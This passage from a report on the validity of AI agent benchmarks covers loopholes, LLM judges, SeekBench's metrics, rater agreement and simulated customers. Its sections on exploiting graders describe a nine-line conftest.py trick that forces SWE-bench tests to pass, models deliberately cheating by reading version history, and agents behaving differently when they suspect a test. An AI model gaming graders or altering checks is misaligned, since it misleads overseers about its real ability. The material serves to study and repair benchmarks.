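The do-nothing loophole has probably survived in part. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) compares releases of the benchmark and reports that the March 2026 version edited some airline tasks but still checks the database and whether the agent told the customer certain required facts. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) reuses 50 of these airline tasks with the same two checks and gives no weight to whether the agent followed the airline's policy. An agent that does nothing should therefore still pass any task that requires no change to the database and no particular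 statement to the customer. Correcting the answer key can create such tasks. For example, one of Cuadron and colleagues' corrections removes a $150 certificate that the original key wrongly gave the customer, so the right outcome is now an unchanged database.

Work on the other benchmarks is uneven. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) presents a tool for finding wrong answer keys in tests of database queries. BIRD, one of the ten benchmarks in the audit, is a test of this kind. Newer benchmarks can avoid some of these flaws from the start. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark whose developers used Zhu and colleagues' checklist, kept the test data away from the agent, and ran pilot studies to find shortcuts before settling on their procedure.

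### Agents that exploit the grader

When an agent that does nothing passes a task, it does so by accident, but a capable agent may find a loophole and use it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches benchmarks for such loopholes and writes programs to exploit them. Its programs got nearly perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task.

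Their attack on SWE-bench, which tests agents on fixing bugs in real software, takes nine lines of code. The benchmark runs its tests in the same environment as the agent's fix. It restores the official test files first, but leaves any new files the agent has added. The testing program automatically loads any `conftest.py` file it finds, and that file can contain code that changes every test result to a pass. The grader then accepts the altered results.

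Wang and colleagues also used their system to repair four benchmarks that had no fatal design flaws. The share of tasks the system could exploit fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and within three rounds it could no longer exploit any task in WebArena or OSWorld. However, this kind of audit shows only whether a benchmark can be exploited, and an agent that could cheat may still solve the tasks honestly.

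In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing runs to find out what the agents had done. They used language models as judges and counted a violation only if the trace showed that the agent had deliberately used a loophole that affected its grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, another programming test, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, and from 2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A common method was to look through the software's version history, which sometimes contained the official fix.

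The rates then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The newer models may have failed the tasks on which the older ones had cheated, which would remove those tasks from the count, but this explains only about 7 points of the fall for Fable 5.1. Luo and colleagues found that the older Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. But the models ran under different conditions, including different access to the version history, and a task counted as a violation if even one passing attempt involved cheating. The rates are therefore better evidence that exploitation was common in these tests than that one model is more honest than another.

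Search agents have an equivalent shortcut. If someone has posted a benchmark's answers online, an agent can find the page and quote it accurately. A rater would see this as excellent use of evidence, and the trace score from the previous section would probably count it. Blocking that page may not be enough if there are copies. Luo and colleagues found that agents could still reach protected information by another route after one of their patches had blocked the first. They now replay the old exploit, run fresh agents on the repaired task and check that legitimate solutions still pass.

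### Agents that recognise a test

A model might also recognise a test and behave differently. This is hard to rule out because some good precautions make a test easier to recognise. Suppose an evaluator rules out recall by writing pages about an invented architect. If the pages all have the same style and no other site mentions the architect, the agent may infer that it is in a test and that the evaluator wants it to follow the pages. The same agent might rely on memory when a customer asks about a real building. Its score would then be a poor predictor of its behaviour in ordinary use, even if it took every test answer from the pages.

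The error could go in either direction. An agent that suspects a test might check its sources more carefully than usual, or it might distrust a page that looks fake. The fall in violations on SWE-Bench Pro could also mean either that GPT-6 Astra has mostly stopped exploiting graders or that it avoids doing so when it suspects that someone will inspect the run. A rate of 0% fits both explanations, which have very different implications for how it will behave at work.

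Searching the trace for remarks such as "this looks like a test" helps only when the model writes down its suspicion. A better check is to ask equivalent questions in two settings, one that looks like a benchmark and one built from real customer requests, and compare the results. A difference would show that the score depends on the setting, although the model recognising a test would be only one possible reason. Trials in actual use are less prone to this problem. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, recommends monitored trials with real users and continued monitoring after release, mainly because benchmarks can't reproduce everything that agents encounter.

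### When a capable agent fails

An agent can also fail a task despite having the competency, often because of the test. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes programming tasks whose tests require one exact error message that the instructions never mention, so a correct program with a slightly different message fails.

Sometimes an agent fails a task because it runs out of time or computing power. Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests work on a computer's command line, repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. In eight, at least one valid approach could not consistently finish within the resources allowed. Nine others relied on something from the internet that had changed. After the repairs, no task remained unsolved. The tasks that had been unsolved therefore partly reflected faults in the test, not only the limits of what agents could do.

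The scaffold can hide a competency too. Cuadron and colleagues added a step in which an auxiliary model reminds the agent of the relevant rules just before it changes a booking. This step, in a setup that also trimmed old parts of the conversation, raised Qwen3-Thinking's score on the corrected airline tasks from 58% to 68%. The agent already had the rules in its instructions, so many of its earlier failures probably happened because it lost track of them, not because it couldn't apply them. Also asking the simulated customer to confirm each change raised the score to 79%, but this second gain is harder to credit to the agent because the customer may have caught some of its mistakes.

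When testing how well an agent uses evidence, it helps to separate finding information from using it. In Sierra's banking tasks, an agent has to search 698 company documents and then take the right steps for a customer. GPT-5.2, the best model Sierra had tested at the time, succeeded on about 25% of the tasks. When the testers gave it exactly the documents it needed, it succeeded on 40%. Poor searching explains some of the failures, but most remained when the agent didn't have to search. The remaining failures don't necessarily show poor use of evidence, since the agent may have understood the documents but carried out the steps in the wrong order.

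If a company plans to use Qwen3-Thinking with the original scaffold, 58% is the right figure. But anyone who says the model can't follow an airline's rules should first try better scaffolds and larger budgets, and treat the best score as a minimum estimate of its ability.

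## Turning agent traces into competency scores

The trace score in the network for evidence use was a single judgement, made for each run, of whether the agent based its answer on a passage it had opened. A more detailed approach is to label every step and calculate scores from the labels. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* does this with SeekBench, a framework for evaluating search agents published in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Following a method for which they cite Cronbach and Meehl, SeekBench's developers label what they can observe, infer competencies from the patterns, and then define a metric for each competency.

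This is a sensible plan, but some of the metrics in the 2025 preprint reward behaviour that few people would call good use of evidence.

### Labelling each step

Experts labelled 190 traces containing over 1,800 steps. The developers started with 12 candidate fields for the experts to fill in and cut them to 8. The main labels are:

| What the expert labels | Options |
|---|---|
| Purpose of a reasoning step | Assessing what is known, forming a plan, synthesising information, or critiquing and correcting |
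| Grounding of a reasoning step | Grounded or not grounded in the evidence the agent had at the time |
| Type of search | Initial, refined, follow-up or repeated |
| Quality of the search results | Sufficient or insufficient |
| Clarity of the search results | Clear or unclear, for instance because two films share a title |

Some of these are closer to raw observation than others. Anyone can spot a repeated search by comparing it with the previous one, but deciding whether results are "sufficient" takes judgement.

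The experts' 190 traces were too few to compare six agents on seven sets of questions, so the developers used GPT-4.1-mini as an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores another model's behaviour. It labelled 28,493 traces with about 284,000 steps. The preprint called SeekBench a benchmark made up of the 190 traces, but the published version more accurately describes them as material for developing and validating the labels. The judge produced nearly all the data behind the agents' scores, so the wording of its instructions matters as much as any formal definition.

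The developers also dropped questions that agents could answer within three attempts without searching, as an evaluator might do to rule out recall. They also dropped ambiguous questions on which an agent got full marks for a guess while GPT-4.1-mini declined to answer and gave a good reason. For example, the search results for "Who developed the CPU?" mentioned several people but credited no single developer.

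The second filter makes accuracy fairer, but it weakens the calibration measure, which is supposed to reflect whether an agent can detect when it has enough evidence. Questions with no well-supported answer are among the best tests of that, so removing them leaves the construct underrepresented.

### Inferring competencies from the labels

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* defines three competencies in its published version:

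- **Groundedness:** the agent's reasoning steps are supported by evidence it has observed.
- **Recovery:** the agent reformulates its searches to recover from low-quality results.
- **Calibration:** the agent correctly assesses whether its current evidence is sufficient to answer.

Recovery and calibration both depend on how good the agent's evidence is at each turn. SeekBench summarises this as an evidence state, *E*. Let *Q* be 1 if the judge labels the search results sufficient and 0 otherwise, and let *C* be 1 if it labels them clear and 0 otherwise. Then

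*E* = *Q* + *C*

A state of 2 means good evidence and 0 means poor evidence. State 1 is harder to interpret because it covers two situations. If the results are clear but lack the answer, the agent should search for something else. If they contain the answer but leave it unclear which of two people it applies to, the agent should work out which one the question means.

Here is an invented trace for the question about where the architect of the Sydney Opera House studied. The answering turn adds no new results, so it keeps the state that the last search produced.

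| Turn | Reasoning | Action and result | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I'll look for the architect's education." | Searches for "opera house architect education" and gets pages on several architects, with nothing about their studies | 0 |
| 2 | "I should name the building." | Searches for "Sydney Opera House architect studied" and gets a page that names Utzon but not where he studied | 1 |
| 3 | "I'll try that again." | Repeats the search and gets the same page | 1 |
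| 4 | "Utzon designed the building, so I'll find his biography." | Searches for "Jørn Utzon biography" and gets a page that says he studied in Copenhagen | 2 |
| 5 | "The biography says he studied in Copenhagen." | Answers "Copenhagen" | 2 |

### The three metrics

The Reasoning Quality Index measures groundedness. Let *G* be 1 for a grounded reasoning step and 0 for any other. The index is the average of *G* over the agent's reasoning steps:

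RQI = (number of grounded steps) / (number of reasoning steps)

In the trace above, the judge would probably label the reasoning at turns 4 and 5 as grounded, because the retrieved pages support both claims. It would label the other three steps as not grounded, which gives an index of 2/5, or 0.4.

The index also depends on how well the agent searches, because an agent with poor results has little to ground its reasoning in. Suppose two agents each ground 60% of their steps when they have good evidence and 10% when they have poor evidence. If one has good evidence for three quarters of its steps and the other for a quarter, their indices will be about 0.48 and 0.23, even though they reason equally well from what they have. SeekBench addresses this by also reporting groundedness separately for each evidence state.

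The Evidence Recovery Function is a curve rather than a single number. In the preprint's definition, a trace recovers at the first turn, *T*, on which it either reaches state 2 or gives a correct answer. The function is the probability of having recovered by turn *t*:

ERF(*t*) = P(*T* ≤ *t*)

The trace above recovers at turn 4. If one of three other traces recovers at turn 2, another at turn 4 and the third never does, the function is 0.25 at turn 2 and 0.75 at turn 4, because one of the four traces has recovered by turn 2 and three have by turn 4. A function that rises more steeply means faster recovery.

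Calibration Error compares the agent with an ideal one that answers if and only if it has good evidence. Let *q*(*k*) be the ideal probability of answering in state *k*, so that *q*(0) = *q*(1) = 0 and *q*(2) = 1. For one trace, the error is

CE = Σ P(*E* = *k*) × |P(answer | *E* = *k*) − *q*(*k*)|

Each probability is a share of the turns in that trace. The agent's overall score is the average error across its traces, so a perfect score is zero.

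In the trace above, the agent spends one turn in state 0 and two in state 1 without answering, which is ideal and adds nothing to the calibration error. It spends two of the five turns in state 2 and answers on one of them. That adds 2/5 × |1/2 − 1|, so the calibration error is 0.2.

### How more bad searches improve the calibration score

If an agent gets poor results on two searches and then guesses, the answering turn keeps the poor state. All three turns are therefore in state 0, and the agent answers on one of them. Its calibration error is 1 × |1/3 − 0|, or about 0.33. If it guessed on its tenth turn, after nine poor searches, the error would be only 0.1.

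We can see why by simplifying the formula. Within each state, the gap between the agent and the ideal is the share of turns on which the agent did the wrong thing. Multiplying by the state's share of the trace and adding up gives

CE = (turns with the wrong decision) / (all turns)

An agent makes a wrong decision when it answers without good evidence or doesn't answer despite having it. An agent that guesses makes one wrong decision, but each earlier turn on which it didn't answer counts as a right one. It can therefore lower its error rate by repeating a useless search several times before it guesses.

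| What the agent does | States | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses on turn 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 |
| Guesses on turn 10 | 0 on all ten turns | 0.10 |
| Finds the biography on turn 4 and answers on turn 5 | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.20 |
| Finds the biography on turn 4, checks another page and answers on turn 6 | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 0.33 |
| Searches five times without success and never answers | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

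The last row is reasonable because an agent with no evidence should not answer. But the ten-turn guess has half the error of the agent that found the biography and answered straight away, and the agent that checked a second page does no better than the one that guessed on turn 3.

The user receives only one answer, and if the agent guessed it on turn 10, the nine earlier searches that found nothing don't make it any better supported. The formula could still be defended on the grounds that each turn is a separate decision and the agent got nine out of ten right, which might be useful to know about its habits.

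The timing of the comparison is also a problem. The agent that found the biography on turn 4 gets an error for not answering on that turn, even though it didn't have the biography when it chose to search and it answered at the first opportunity. An evaluator could fix this by comparing each decision with the evidence the agent had *before* it acted. The error for that trace would then correctly be zero. The guesses would still be errors, and the one on turn 10 would still look better than the one on turn 3.

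To remove the effect of length, an evaluator can count each trace once and report two rates:

- **Overconfident answers:** the share of traces in which the agent answers without sufficient evidence.
- **Overcautious abstentions:** the share in which it has sufficient evidence but never answers.

SeekBench already reports rates very similar to these alongside the calibration error, and the rates show a much larger difference between trained and untrained agents. The two rates together fell from 66% for the untrained model to 44% for agents trained to search with reinforcement learning, while the calibration error fell only from 0.33 to 0.31.

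Keeping the rates separate also lets a company decide which mistake is worse. An invented refund policy may cost the company much more than making a customer wait for a human to reply. Extra searches after the agent has found the answer affect cost and speed, so the evaluator can report them as a delay rather than as poor calibration.

### Enough evidence for what?

These rates still depend on the evidence state. The judge is instructed to base that state on whether the results are likely to answer the search query, but it should be based on the original question, which is what the user cares about. The difference may be small when one search can answer the question, but it can be large in four of SeekBench's seven question sets, which require the agent to combine several facts.

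Suppose an agent is asked where the architect of the Sydney Opera House studied. It searches for who designed the building and finds a page naming Jørn Utzon. The results are clear and fully answer the search query, so the state is 2. The agent notices that Utzon was Danish and guesses "Copenhagen" on its next turn. SeekBench would not count this as overconfident because the trace reached good evidence, even though the agent found nothing about where Utzon studied.

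A more careful agent makes the same first search, then finds a biography with a second search and answers from it. It is in state 2 on all three turns, so its calibration error is 2/3, compared with 1/2 for the agent that guessed. Correcting the timing would still leave the careful agent with the higher error, 1/3 compared with zero, because the formula would count its second search as unnecessary.

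A better approach is to list what the answer requires and check the evidence for each part. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, do this for questions with several constraints. Their Epistemic Ledger tracks the evidence for each constraint and what the agent believes about it during the search. For the Opera House question, a ledger would have one entry for who designed the building and another for where that person studied. The evidence would be sufficient only when it supported both.

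Recording the agent's beliefs is also useful, because SeekBench infers calibration only from whether the agent answers. One agent might write "I couldn't find where Utzon studied, but my best guess is Copenhagen". It has assessed its evidence correctly, and may have answered only because its scaffold demanded an answer after ten turns. Another agent might wrongly believe it had confirmed the answer, a pattern that Ko and colleagues found frequently and call illusory completion. SeekBench would count both agents as overconfident, but only the second has misjudged its evidence. The first might only need an instruction that lets it leave a question unanswered.

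An agent's written beliefs may not reflect what drove its answer, so a ledger of those beliefs isn't enough on its own to explain the answer. But it at least helps a scorer distinguish a mistaken assessment from an openly stated guess.

### When a correct answer counts as recovery

The recovery metric has a different flaw because it counts a correct answer as recovery. Suppose two agents each make three poor searches and then guess. One guesses "Copenhagen", which is correct, and the other guesses "Oslo". The metric credits only the first agent with recovery, although neither improved its searches or found any evidence.

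This matters most when agents remember many answers. Suppose two agents each start with poor results on 100 questions and reach good evidence on 30. If one also answers 40 of the remaining questions from memory, its recovery rate will be 70%, compared with 30% for the other. The recovery rate then mixes recall with evidence use, which is the same problem that made accuracy hard to interpret and that labelling the trace was supposed to remove.

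Counting correct answers as recovery also makes one of SeekBench's findings partly circular. The most accurate agent had the best recovery curve, and the developers concluded that agent designers should prioritise searching that adapts to poor results. They may well be right, but a more accurate agent gets a higher recovery score even if it searches no better.

The effect in SeekBench's own data is probably small. The trained agents answered without ever reaching good evidence in about 35% of traces, and when they had no supporting evidence, their answers were right about 8% of the time. If that accuracy held for all such traces, about 3% of all traces would contain a correct answer given without good evidence, or somewhat more if partial evidence helped. SeekBench filtered out questions that agents could answer without searching, which presumably kept this figure down. An evaluator who copied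 the metric but not the filter could therefore get a much larger distortion.

The obvious fix is to count a trace as recovered only when poor results are followed by good evidence, and to report accuracy separately. If a retest then showed that agents with better recovery were also more accurate, we would learn something about the agents. If sufficiency were judged against the whole question, finding Utzon's name would also no longer count as a complete recovery.

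An evaluator must also decide how to treat traces that end before the agent recovers. To compare types of search, SeekBench used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers often use to estimate survival when some patients leave a study early. The method assumes that those who leave would have fared about as well as those who stay. This assumption is doubtful for search agents, which may give up on the hardest questions first.

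For example, suppose 10 traces start with poor results. On turn 2, two of them reach good evidence and four end in guesses. On turn 3, two of the remaining four reach good evidence. Only 4 of the 10 have recovered, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate is

1 − (8/10 × 2/4) = 60%

The method drops the four guesses from the calculation when they end, which assumes that half of them would have recovered on turn 3. The 40% figure is a better measure of what agents actually achieve because it counts guessing without evidence as a failure to recover. The higher figure estimates what would happen if no agent ever gave up, and is useful only if the assumption about turn 3 holds.

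### Why plans get low marks for grounding

The flaw in the grounding score comes from a rule in the judge's instructions. The judge extracts the factual claims from a reasoning step and looks for a passage that supports each one almost word for word. It marks the step as not grounded if any claim lacks this support, or if the step contains only planning text and no factual claims.

That second rule explains the 0.4 in the worked trace. The agent made two factual claims, and the pages supported both. It lost marks for "I'll look for the architect's education", "I should name the building" and "I'll try that again", none of which is a claim that evidence could support. The third is a poor plan because it repeats a failed search, not because it lacks a source.

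Planning was the weakest type of reasoning for every agent, with scores below 0.2. SeekBench interprets this as a sign that agents struggle to break questions down and plan their searches, but the scoring rule could also explain the low scores. An agent that writes short, purely practical plans will score near zero however good the plans are, while one that restates a fact before each plan will score well. The rule doesn't explain everything, since two agents scored above 0.5 on planning steps when they had good evidence. But the score alone doesn't show how much of the weakness is in the agents.

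High agreement between the judge and human experts would not reveal this. Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, argues that a language model that codes text as humans do is reliable, but that this agreement does not establish construct validity, because the model may reach the right code through something that merely correlates with the construct. SeekBench's planning rule is a simpler case. A person and a model who both follow it will agree that "I'll find his biography" is not grounded, so the planning score will be low whichever of them does the labelling.

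A repaired score would have a third label, "no factual claim", and leave those steps out:

grounded share = (grounded steps) / (steps with at least one factual claim)

The worked trace would then score 2/2. An agent could also get a perfect score by making only one safe claim, so the evaluator should report how many steps contained claims. Planning needs its own measure, such as whether each search targets a part of the answer that is still missing. The plan at turn 4 met that standard, but the plan at turn 3 did not.

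Requiring almost verbatim support also causes trouble for some factual claims. Suppose one page says that Utzon studied at the Royal Danish Academy of Fine Arts, and another says that the academy is in Copenhagen. A strict judge could reject an agent's claim that Utzon studied in Copenhagen because no single passage states it, even though we want agents to combine evidence in this way. An agent that copies a sentence from a biography doesn't run this risk. The rule would be even less suitable for agents that analyse data, because a claim such as "sales fell in the second quarter" may follow from two numbers in a table without appearing anywhere as text. The judge could instead check whether the retrieved evidence implies the claim, but that requires more judgement and raters might disagree more often.

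When the judge assesses a claim also matters. An agent might begin by writing "I think Jørn Utzon designed it, so I'll check his biography". The claim about Utzon comes from memory, so the judge is right to say that no retrieved evidence supports it yet. But this is a good way to start a search if the agent then confirms the claim. An evaluator could penalise the agent only for claims it never checked, and not for those it later confirmed.

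### Whether the published version fixes this

The published definition of recovery refers only to reformulating searches after low-quality results, not to correct answers, so it fits the repaired metric better than the preprint's formula. This is only weak evidence that the developers changed the calculation, because the preprint's discussion of its results also described recovery as reaching good evidence, even though its formula included correct answers. The published definitions of groundedness and calibration are close to the earlier ones and don't specify how to treat planning text or long runs of poor searches.

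Anyone who wants to compare agents on SeekBench should check which rules the developers' released code applies, rather than assume that any of these repairs has been made. An evaluator with the labelled traces could make two of the corrections in an afternoon, by recalculating recovery without correct answers and calibration with each trace counted once. The other two would require new labels, because "not grounded" doesn't distinguish a false claim from a plan, and "sufficient" refers to the query instead of the question.

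## How far human and AI raters agree

GPT-4.1-mini produced nearly all of SeekBench's labels. If another model or a person would have labelled many steps differently, the agents' scores depend partly on the choice of rater. Developers therefore have several raters label the same traces independently and check how often they agree.

Low agreement between raters can mean that the construct needs a clearer definition. Caban cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of language models' replies about mental health. On one statistic, they agreed less than chance would predict. Caban attributes the disagreement to the definition of safety, since better-qualified raters would be hard to find.

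High agreement is necessary for valid ratings but not sufficient, because raters can share a mistake. In the extreme case, an automatic grader that checks only whether an answer contains "Copenhagen" is perfectly consistent, but it will wrongly accept "Utzon never studied in Copenhagen" every time. An LLM judge can likewise match human labels on most answers but still reward answers that ignore a change in the evidence.

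### Agreement beyond chance

Raters can agree often just because one label is common. If two raters each call 90% of steps grounded at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In an invented example, two raters label 400 steps:

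| | B: grounded | B: not grounded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: grounded | 335 | 25 | 360 |
| A: not grounded | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 350 | 50 | 400 |

They agree on 360 steps, or 90%. Rater A calls 90% of steps grounded and rater B 87.5%, so by chance both would say "grounded" for 78.75% of steps and "not grounded" for 1.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 80%, and

κ = (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.5

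The table shows that the raters often disagreed about which steps were ungrounded, despite 90% agreement overall. Of the 65 steps that at least one rater called ungrounded, both raters gave that label to only 25. An evaluator looking for unsupported claims would get quite different lists from the two raters.

Cohen's kappa is meant for two raters who both put every item into a category. Fleiss' kappa covers three or more raters, who may change from item to item as long as each item gets the same number of ratings. Krippendorff's alpha also copes with missing ratings, and with scales on which some disagreements are worse than others:

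α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The evaluator chooses how much each disagreement counts. If the weights are squared differences on a scale from 1 to 5, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5, whereas the two count equally in the basic kappas.

For a fixed panel of more than two raters, the average Cohen's kappa over all pairs is a reasonable summary, so Caban's claim that using kappa with more than two raters makes the result invalid seems too strong. The objection is stronger when the raters change from item to item, because there is no stable pair to calculate a kappa for.

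### What SeekBench's kappas cover

According to the preprint of *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, SeekBench's three human experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.811. The LLM judges' agreement with the experts was somewhat lower:

| Judge | Kappa with human experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.754 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, the judge used at scale | 0.731 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.693 |

The abstract of the version published at ICLR gives no kappas, so these remain preprint figures.

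The agreement figures are good, but they average over easy labels, such as whether a search repeats the last one, and hard ones, such as whether its results are sufficient. A judge with a kappa of 0.90 on the easy labels and 0.56 on the hard ones would also average 0.73. The recovery and calibration scores depend on the sufficiency and clarity labels, so an evaluator who uses these scores needs the separate kappas for those two labels.

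The developers also dropped or merged labels on which the experts' kappa was below 0.5. This is common practice, but it partly selects for labels that happened to do well on these traces, so agreement on new traces may be lower. Dropping labels can also narrow the construct. If experts can't agree on whether an agent weighed conflicting sources fairly, dropping that label raises the average kappa but leaves an important part of evidence use unmeasured.

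The preprint gives two reasons to consider its metrics valid. The first is high agreement between raters, which supports only the metrics' reliability. The second, which is more relevant, is that agents trained with reinforcement learning were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they answered with poor evidence. However, the obscurity of some questions could also explain this gap, since obscure questions tend to produce both bad search results and wrong answers.

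### A judge that suits one agent's style

A judge can have a high overall kappa and still favour one agent. In an invented example, Agents A and B each ground 60% of their reasoning steps in their sources, but A copies sentences while B paraphrases. The judge looks for near-verbatim support, so it recognises 95% of A's grounded steps but only 75% of B's. It also wrongly accepts 10% of each agent's ungrounded steps.

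Let *p* be the true share of grounded steps, *s* the share of those that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of ungrounded steps that it wrongly accepts. Then

share labelled grounded = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

This gives 61% for Agent A and 49% for Agent B, a 12-point gap between two equally grounded agents. Labelling more traces would only make the false gap look more certain. If each agent contributed the same number of steps, the judge's overall kappa with the truth would be about 0.73, almost the same as GPT-4.1-mini's kappa with SeekBench's experts.

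Errors distort the comparison less when they are the same for both agents. If *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.1 for both, a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 16, but the better agent still scores higher.

To check for the harmful kind, experts can label a random sample of each agent's steps and estimate *s* and *f* separately. The evaluator can then correct the scores:

*p* = (share labelled grounded − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

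For Agent B, the corrected rate is (0.49 − 0.10) / (0.75 − 0.10), or 60%. The accuracy of the correction depends on the sample. If SeekBench's 190 traces were divided evenly among its six agents, each would have about 32. That might be enough to reveal a large difference in judge error between agents, but not a small one.

A difference in judge error between agents would matter for one of SeekBench's main conclusions, that reinforcement learning fails to teach agents grounded reasoning. The untrained model with a few examples in its prompt scored 0.27 on the grounding index, while Search-R1, a trained agent, scored 0.08. The difference in judge error would have to be very large to explain that gap alone. But training may well change how an agent writes, and the rule that marks plans as ungrounded could add to the effect.

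### How often papers report agreement

Caban examined 55 papers on evaluation from 2022 to 2026 to see how they reported agreement between raters:

| What the paper reports | Papers |
|---|---|
| No agreement statistic | 26 |
| A statistic that does not suit the ratings | 11 |
| Only a percentage of agreement | 5 |
| A suitable statistic, incompletely explained | 2 |
| A suitable statistic, with a rationale | 11 |

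Caban describes the 26 papers in the first row as having no chance-corrected statistic. The five that give only a percentage also lack one, so the total is 31.

We can't infer from these counts how common the problem is in the field, because Caban picked prominent and relevant papers from nine categories and defined three of the categories by the kind of agreement reporting he expected to find. Some of the papers are not about agents, such as the one on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. Five of the 55 contain no ratings of their own, and about half of the other 50 lack a chance-corrected statistic.

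Several other papers, including those on τ-bench and SWE-bench, grade agents with fixed rules. As Caban acknowledges, a fixed rule has no second rater to disagree with, so the missing evidence is a comparison between the rule and human judgement. Fixed rules can agree poorly with people. In a study by Gurram that Caban cites, a grader that searched for matching text had a kappa of 0.049 with each of two people, whose kappa with each other was 0.835. A single GPT-4o-mini judge reached 0.567 and a panel of three language models reached 0.432, so adding judges doesn't necessarily improve agreement.

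Caban coded all 55 papers and then had three language models code the full texts independently. The four raters agreed well on which statistic each paper reported (α = 0.834), but much less on whether that statistic suited the ratings (α = 0.536). Caban's headline figure, that 80% of the papers have missing, unsuitable or incomplete statistics, depends on the second judgement and ranged from 61% to 84% across the four raters. The count of papers with no statistic is more reliable. Even so, 8–10% of the quotations that the models gave as evidence for their codes did not appear in the papers.

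### Simulated customers

Raters can also agree about a conversation that no real customer would have had. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Changing the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulation underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

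Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Suppose an agent completes 70% of moderate tasks and 30% of hard ones with real customers, but 80% and 20% with simulated customers. If there are as many moderate tasks as hard ones, both averages are 50%, and the simulation looks accurate to anyone who compares only the averages.

The simulated customers were also worse substitutes for some groups, especially speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Caban reports that the study's calibration error, which measures the gap between results with simulated and real customers, was 11.7% for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company with many customers in the second group would learn less from the same test.

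*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 τ-bench tasks and suggests why the results differ. The simulated customers gave more information at the start than people did and pushed back less when something went wrong. They also often rated the agent more generously afterwards. A test that uses simulators as both customers and raters could therefore make the task easier and overrate the agent's performance.

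Simulated users could also make search agents' tasks easier than real users would. A simulated user might ask where Jørn Utzon, the architect of the Sydney Opera House, studied, while a person might ask where "the opera house guy" studied. To answer the person, the agent first has to find the architect's name, and it might pick the wrong opera house.

### Multiplying the losses

Caban combines problems with tasks, simulated users and grading in a single formula:

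*V*(total) ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃

Here *V*₁ is how closely the tasks match those the construct calls for, *V*₂ is how well results from simulated users agree with results from real users, and *V*₃ is how well the grader agrees with an independent reference. If these are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75, the total is at most 0.42. Caban calls the formula heuristic because he has not proved it. He argues by analogy with a signal that gets noisier at each stage, and assumes the losses are independent.

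The multiplication is easiest to justify if each number is a share of runs. Suppose 70% of runs use a sound task, 80% have a realistic user and 75% get the correct grade. If these are independent, 42% of runs have no problem at any stage. But that share could be as high as 70% if the problems occur in the same runs, or as low as 25% if no run has more than one. So even on this reading, 42% is an upper limit only if the stages are independent. Caban says the limit still holds when one company's models do all three jobs and share biases, but shared biases could make the problems overlap.

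The three numbers also aren't proportions of the same quantity. A kappa of 0.75 doesn't mean the grader is right 75% of the time. In the example with 400 steps, the raters agreed on 90% of them but had a kappa of 0.5. Validity also depends on the inference being made, so the same test could support a claim about accuracy well but a claim about evidence use badly.

Caban does not calculate a total for any published benchmark, because *V*₃ is undefined or unmeasured for every one he considers. His estimates for the other two factors are rough. For τ-bench's retail tasks, he takes *V*₂ from the study of simulated customers, but he takes *V*₁ from the ten-benchmark audit's figure for airline tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing. Checking all three stages is still good advice, and an evaluator can report the results separately without multiplying them.

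### Three ways to grade the same conversation

In an example from *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, a customer asks an airline agent to cancel a booking. The airline's policy forbids it, but the agent cancels anyway and the conversation ends politely. The benchmark's built-in score is a fail because the final database is wrong. An LLM judge that reads the conversation gives the agent a pass. A simple check of the trace reports that the agent changed the database when it shouldn't have.

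Sungbin Im's study applied these methods to 2,160 conversations from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Two agents, based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, each attempted 50 airline and 40 retail tasks three times under each of four sets of safeguards. The main judge was GPT-4.1-mini.

When the judge graded the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the built-in score on only 56.2% of conversations. It passed about 96% of all conversations, including 929 of the 1,007 that the built-in score failed. A judge that passes nearly everything will often agree with another grader by chance. Kappa corrects for this, and it is only about 0.07 between the judge and the built-in score. The judge's kappa with itself is roughly 0.8, so inconsistency explains little of the disagreement.

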